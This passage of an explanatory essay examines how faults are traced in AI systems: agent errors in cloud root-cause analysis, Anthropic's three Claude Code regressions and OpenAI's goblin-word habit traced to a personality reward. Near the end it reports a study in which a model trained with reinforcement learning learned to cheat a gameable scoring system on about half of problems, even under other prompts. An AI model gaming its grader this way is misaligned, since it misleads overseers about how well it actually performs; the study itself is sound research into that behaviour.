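| Misread which side of a call a signal described | 86% | 62% |
| Trusted the most prominent anomaly | 42% | 33% |
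| Took silence or missing data as a sign of health | 30% | 44% |
| Kept an early guess despite later evidence | 28% | 35% |
| Didn't check that the cause came before the symptom | 4% | 9% |

Sonnet's most common error in its wrong diagnoses is to blame the calling service for a fault in the service it called, or the other way round, which can reverse cause and effect. These percentages describe only failures, and Sonnet named a correct service in 90% of the 500 cases.

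Older models had similar problems. *Why Do AI Agents Systematically Fail at Cloud Root Cause Analysis?* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,675 attempts by five models at the OpenRCA questions. The agents misinterpreted data in 71% of attempts, skipped relevant measurements or components in 64%, and mistook a symptom for the cause in 40%. Models have a related problem with written reports. *CloudIR-Bench* (2026) found that when the correct answer has the form "A due to B", they tend to repeat A, which is usually in the incident summary, and miss B.

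More searching doesn't reliably help. In Lu and colleagues' study, wrong diagnoses took more rounds of investigation than correct ones. Part of the reason is probably that hard cases take longer and go wrong more often. When Kim and colleagues warned Claude Sonnet 4 about the common mistakes, it acknowledged the warnings but kept making the same mistakes. Lu and colleagues had more success with newer models by adding checks before and after the investigation and a summary of the available data. Accuracy rose in all 14 combinations of agent, model and test, by 3.5 to 35.1 percentage points.

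An agent can also name the right component for the wrong reasons. *OpenRCA 2.0* (Fang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 500 failures in which the path from fault to symptom was known. On average, the models named at least one faulty service in 76.0% of cases, but connected it to the symptom by a correct path in only 61.5%. They identified the exact set of causes in 20.7%. To choose a repair, an engineer needs to know the path as well as the component, as Cloudflare's four links show.

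All these agents worked from recorded data, so they couldn't test their answers by changing the system. Huang and colleagues describe an engineer at a large cloud company who could. During an incident, active database sessions had dropped from 391 to 52, and he blamed the database. Half an hour later, a colleague reported that repairing it hadn't helped. They then found that processor use in another part of the system had jumped from 1.6% to 98%, and restarting that part brought every service back.

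## Claude Code and ChatGPT's goblins: tracing changes in AI products

Cloudflare's engineers could see that something had broken because their network was returning errors. Faults in AI products can be harder to notice, because the product keeps working and only the quality or style of its answers changes. In April 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each published an account of tracing such a change. Anthropic investigated why users thought its coding assistant had got worse, and OpenAI investigated why its models kept mentioning goblins.

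### Three changes to Claude Code

Claude Code lets Anthropic's Claude models read, edit and run a user's code. In March and April 2026, users complained that it had become less intelligent, forgetful and repetitive. Several said they had cancelled their subscriptions, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic, in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, traced the complaints to three separate changes:

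| Change | Dates | Users affected |
|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Those on Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.6 who kept the default |
| Bug that kept deleting Claude's earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | Those on the same models who resumed a session after more than an hour |
| Instruction to write less | 16 to 20 April | Those on Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 or Opus 4.7 |

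All three were changes to the product around the models. Developers who used the same models directly through Anthropic's programming interface did not have these problems, so Anthropic could quickly rule out the models and the servers that run them.

Users saw changes at different times. Someone who had chosen high effort and never left a session idle would have noticed nothing until 16 April. A user who kept the default effort and often left sessions idle might have seen Claude Code get worse on 4 March and again on 26 March, improve on 7 and 10 April, and get worse once more on 16 April. Together, their complaints looked like a single decline with no clear beginning, and at first Anthropic couldn't distinguish them from the normal variation in user feedback.

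An overall failure rate can also hide this kind of fault. Suppose 10% of sessions normally fail, and a bug doubles this rate in the 5% of sessions it affects. Out of 1,000 sessions, 105 will fail instead of 100. Chance alone typically moves the total by nine or ten, so nobody would notice the extra five. Someone who checked only the 50 affected sessions would find ten failures instead of the expected five, but they would first have to guess which sessions to check.

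Anthropic deliberately lowered the default effort setting from high to medium. Some users had waited so long for answers that the program seemed frozen, and Anthropic's tests had found that medium effort gave slightly worse results much faster. Anthropic announced the change inside the program and then made the setting easier to find, but most users stayed on medium. Anthropic restored the high default only after users said they would rather have the better answers. The number of people who keep a default therefore seems to be poor evidence of what they prefer.

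### The bug that engineers couldn't reproduce

Claude's reasoning normally stays in the conversation so the model can refer back to why it made each edit. Anthropic's servers also keep a temporary copy of recent conversations, called a cache, which makes the next request cheaper, but they discard it when a session has been idle for a while. Anthropic decided to delete old reasoning when a user came back after an hour away, since the servers would have to process the whole conversation again anyway.

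The program should have done this once, but after one long break it deleted all but the latest block of reasoning on every turn for the rest of the session. Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had chosen its approach. Because of the repeated deletions, the cached copies also no longer matched, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected. The forgetfulness and the faster use of limits therefore probably had a common cause, though they looked like separate problems.

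Two unrelated experiments made the bug hard to reproduce. One was an internal test of a change to how Anthropic's servers queued messages. The other changed how Claude Code displayed reasoning, which happened to suppress the bug in most command-line sessions, even when engineers tested the version that customers had. As with the thermostat, the cause was real but the correlation was missing where people looked for it, so an engineer who compared resumed sessions with fresh ones could have found no difference and wrongly concluded that long breaks were harmless.

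Engineers can expose such a bug by copying an affected user's setup exactly, confirming that the fault appears, and then switching the differences back one at a time. Anthropic needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause. It now plans to have more staff use the public version.

Automated tests and several rounds of code review had also missed the bug. Anthropic later ran its automatic code reviewer on the faulty change. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it had all the relevant code, and Opus 4.6 did not. One bug is not enough evidence to compare two models, and a reviewer in March would not have known that this change deserved special attention.

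### Removing one line at a time

A system prompt is a set of instructions that a company places before every conversation. Opus 4.7 tended to write at length, so Anthropic added a line to the system prompt limiting Claude to 25 words between actions and 100 words in a final answer, unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal tests showed no harm.

While investigating the complaints, Anthropic ran ablations, removing lines from the prompt and running a wider range of tests on each version than before. One test showed that the length limits had lowered the scores of both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 by 3%. Anthropic removed the limits in its next release.

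A loss of this size is easy to miss. Suppose a model solves 50% of its tasks under one prompt and 47% under another, and engineers try each prompt on 500 different tasks. The difference between the two scores would have a standard deviation of 3.2 percentage points from chance alone, which is slightly more than the real loss. To have an 80% chance of detecting the loss at the usual 5% significance level, the engineers would need over 4,300 tasks for each prompt. Testing both prompts on the same tasks can reduce that number, because some of the random variation then cancels out.

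Testing many lines also produces some false alarms by chance, and Anthropic doesn't say how many lines it tested or give a margin of error for the 3% drop. But the drop appeared in two models, which makes a fluke less likely.

Removing one line at a time can also miss causes that work together. If a prompt has two instructions to keep answers short, removing either one may change nothing, as with the two late threads in the Npgsql and Kafka section. Testing every pair of lines would catch this, but a 20-line prompt has 190 pairs. The problem also arises in practice, since Anthropic says the length limits did damage in combination with other prompt changes.

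InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) describes a user who found the brevity instructions still in place after Anthropic had announced their removal. He wrote a script to counteract them and got better results, which InfoQ takes as confirmation that the length limits had done harm. But the script addressed five problems at once, including Claude's failure to re-read its sources, so any of those corrections could have produced the improvement.

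### A decline that began in February

Users also looked for the cause. benvanik (2026) published an analysis that Claude wrote from the logs of 6,852 sessions, *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*. (InfoQ credits an audit with the same totals to Stella Laurenzo.) The analysis attributed the decline in quality to a change that hid Claude's reasoning from users, because the change's rollout "correlates precisely" with the decline. The share of hidden reasoning rose from 1.5% on 5 March to 58% on 8 March, the day of a separate report that quality had fallen.

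The same logs suggest that the decline had started earlier. One sign of careful work is how many files Claude reads for each edit it makes:

| Week beginning | Files read per edit |
|---|---|
| 2 February | 6.3 |
| 9 February | 5.2 |
| 16 February | 2.8 |
| 23 February | 3.2 |
| 2 March | 2.5 |
| 9 March | 2.2 |
| 16 March | 1.7 |

Most of the fall came before Anthropic hid anything. Boris Cherny (bcherny) of the Claude Code team replied that the change affected only what users could see, not how much Claude reasoned. In early March, the user also went from running one to three sessions at once to running five to ten or more, across ten projects.

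Anthropic's explanation also doesn't easily account for the February figures, because none of the three changes it cites came before 4 March. Cherny's reply mentions an earlier change, the 9 February launch of Opus 4.6 with adaptive thinking, which lets the model decide how long to reason. The model and adaptive thinking arrived together, so the timing can't show which of them affected the figures, if either did. The user may also have moved from exploring code to writing it, which would lower the number of reads per edit without any change in Claude.

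In another exchange, bcherny read transcripts from a user whose sessions had been on high effort throughout, so the lower default couldn't have caused the errors. Claude had done no reasoning on the turns where it invented facts, and had reasoned at length on the turns it got right. bcherny suspected adaptive thinking and suggested switching it off. The link between missing reasoning and invented facts is still a correlation, because the model might skip reasoning on kinds of request that it would get wrong anyway. Repeating the same requests with adaptive thinking off would test whether it was the cause.

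Anthropic has good evidence that each of its three changes did harm, but that doesn't rule out a fourth cause.

### Three faults in 2025

Anthropic had dealt with overlapping faults the previous summer. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) lists a routing error that affected 16% of requests to Sonnet 4 in its worst hour, a server misconfiguration that corrupted the output of three models, and a compiler bug that affected Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks. Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of chip, and the symptoms varied between them. The company described the result as "a confusing mix of reports that didn't point to any single cause".

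These faults were in the systems that run the models, whereas the 2026 faults were in the product built around the models. Users could hardly have told the difference, because in both cases they just saw worse answers.

The apparent start of a problem can also be misleading. According to Anthropic's incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), one bug affected a small share of Sonnet 4 requests from 5 August, and its impact grew from 29 August. An engineer who looked only at changes made on 29 August might have found what caused the bug to affect more requests but missed the bug itself.

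### Where the goblins were

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains that the company's models had developed a habit of putting goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, ChatGPT used "goblin" 175% more often and "gremlin" 52% more often. The increase was much larger with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI looked for the cause.

ChatGPT users could choose a personality, which added a system prompt. The "Nerdy" prompt asked for a playful mentor who enjoyed the strangeness of the world. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". All the other responses, 97.5% of the total, shared the remaining 33.3% of mentions. The ratio between the two rates is

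$$\frac{66.7/2.5}{33.3/97.5}\approx\frac{26.7}{0.34}\approx 78$$

so "goblin" was about 78 times as common in Nerdy responses as elsewhere.

OpenAI argued that a general fashion for the word would have spread more evenly. That seems right, but a ratio of 78 still has several possible explanations. A request for playful language might produce goblins without any special training. People who choose a nerdy personality may also ask more questions about fantasy games. OpenAI could test these explanations by giving the model the same questions with and without the Nerdy prompt. Even if the test showed that the prompt brought out the habit, OpenAI still wouldn't know how the model had acquired it.

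### Rewards and imitation

OpenAI suspected **reinforcement learning**, a stage of training. In this stage, the model writes answers, an automatic system gives each one a score called a reward, and the training process makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. One reward measured how well an answer suited the Nerdy personality.

OpenAI used Codex to compare answers that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that didn't. In 76.2% of the datasets, the Nerdy reward tended to give higher scores to the answers with those words. Comparing answers to the same task removes one confounder, because some tasks, such as those about folklore, might lead to both more mentions of goblins and higher scores.

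The 76.2% gives only the direction of the difference in each dataset, not its size, and OpenAI doesn't say how many datasets there were. The smallest number that gives 76.2% is 21, with 16 in favour of goblins. If each dataset were a coin toss, at least 16 of the 21 would favour goblins 1.3% of the time. OpenAI also noticed this reward while looking through several, which makes a chance finding more likely. However, the ChatGPT figures had already pointed to Nerdy, so OpenAI had reason to suspect this reward before it searched.

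Answers with goblins may also have been more playful in other ways, and the reward may have favoured the playfulness. OpenAI could check by replacing "goblin" with a duller word, leaving the rest of the answer unchanged, and scoring it again. Whether the reward favoured the word or the playfulness matters for repairing the reward, but it matters less for explaining the habit, because training reinforces whatever tends to accompany a high score.

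A slight preference can have a large effect if training keeps applying it. For example, if one answer in 1,000 mentions a goblin and each round of training raises the odds by 10%, about one in ten will mention one after 50 rounds. In practice, PC Gamer reports that goblin mentions under Nerdy rose 3,881% between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, making them about 40 times as common.

The reward can't have created the habit from nothing, because it can only favour words that the model already uses. Ace Linguist (2026) found "gremlin" in a ChatGPT conversation from November 2024 and "goblin" in one from March 2025, long before GPT-5.1. One person's chats can't show how common the words were, but they suggest that training amplified an existing habit. OpenAI accepts that the pattern may have begun before the company noticed it.

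### Goblins without the Nerdy prompt

OpenAI applied the Nerdy reward only when the model had the Nerdy prompt, yet the model also mentioned goblins more often without the prompt. During training, OpenAI found that mentions rose by nearly the same proportion with and without it. For example, if they rose from 1% to 5% of answers with the prompt, they might have risen from 0.02% to 0.1% without it. OpenAI concluded that the habit had spread from Nerdy training to the model's other behaviour.

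OpenAI also proposed a way for the habit to carry over into later models. In **supervised fine-tuning**, a model learns by imitating example answers, some of which earlier models wrote. If the reward makes a model mention goblins more often and some of its answers become examples, the next model learns to mention goblins even if nobody rewards it. OpenAI found many examples containing goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. That model never had a Nerdy personality in ChatGPT, but it mentioned the creatures even more often than GPT-5.4 did.

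The parallel rise is weaker evidence than it seems that the goblins spread from one condition to the other. Any two quantities that both increase during training will correlate, as Yule's marriages and deaths did over the years. Goblins in the fine-tuning data, or another reward that favoured playful writing, could have raised both rates by the same proportion without any such spread. The same-task comparison makes OpenAI's explanation the most likely one for the rise under Nerdy. The explanation is also plausible for the goblins elsewhere, but it has much less direct support there.

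### Several remedies at once

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured goblins and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had begun training before OpenAI found the cause, so OpenAI added an instruction for Codex not to mention such creatures unless they were clearly relevant. Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’* reports that the instruction appeared twice in the prompt.

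This was a sensible way to get rid of goblins but a poor way to find out where they came from. If a future model rarely mentions them, the filter may be the only reason, because a model that sees fewer goblins in its examples should write about them less, wherever the habit began. The Codex instruction also hides how strong the habit still is. OpenAI published a command that removes the instruction, so anyone can compare Codex with and without it, but this measures only the instruction's effect.

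Goblin mentions fell in GPT-5.4 Thinking after OpenAI retired Nerdy, but this is weak evidence about whether the reward caused them. If Nerdy produced two-thirds of all mentions and its users then got ordinary responses, the total should fall by about two-thirds, whatever had taught the model to mention goblins.

### The missing training run

OpenAI reports no training run that differed from another only in the Nerdy reward. To make one, it could take two copies of the same partly trained model and continue training both with the same tasks and settings, but switch off the reward for one of them. It would then count goblins in each copy's answers, with and without the Nerdy prompt. If the copy with the reward shows the familiar rise in both conditions, the other copy could give several results:

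| Goblin mentions in the copy without the reward | Meaning |
|---|---|
| No rise with or without the prompt | The reward caused both rises |
| No rise with the prompt, the usual rise without it | The reward caused only the rise under Nerdy |
| The usual rise in both conditions | Neither rise needed the reward |
| A smaller rise | The reward caused part of the increase |

Training involves chance, so OpenAI would need several such pairs to be sure of a small difference. If goblins rose as usual in both conditions, that wouldn't fully rule out the reward as a cause, since another reward might be enough to produce them by itself. To test the feedback loop, OpenAI could fine-tune a new model on each copy's answers and see whether only one of the new models picked up the habit. These experiments would cost far more than deleting the reward, which may be why OpenAI, which just wanted fewer goblins,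 didn't run them.

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, ran a controlled experiment on a related question with small language models. They used supervised fine-tuning to teach models to mention goblins, either with no system prompt or with a prompt that described a character, and then tested them with other prompts as well:

| Goblin training | Mentions with the character's prompt | Mentions with other prompts |
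|---|---|---|
| No system prompt | 40.2% | 46.4% |
| Character prompt | 63.8% | 0.4% |
| No system prompt, then character prompt | 72.8% | 68.0% |

When the models learned the habit only in character, it almost never appeared under other prompts. When they already had the habit, training in character raised mentions under other prompts from 46.4% to 68.0%. Whether a habit taught under one prompt spreads to others therefore depends heavily on what the model learned before. In a separate test with the opening sentence of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt, mentions of goblins again appeared mostly under that prompt.

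Rewards may spread habits more easily than examples do. Zhao and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train a model on programming problems, with a prompt describing an expert programmer and a scoring system that the model could cheat. The model never cheated before training, but afterwards it cheated on 49.8% of problems with that prompt and 41.8% with no system prompt. This shows that a reward given under one prompt can change behaviour under another. A reward for goblins might not have spread as far, because an expert programmer may be closer to the model's usual manner than a nerdy mentor is. But the old ChatGPT conversations suggest that OpenAI's models already had a slight tendency to mention goblins when the Nerdy training began.
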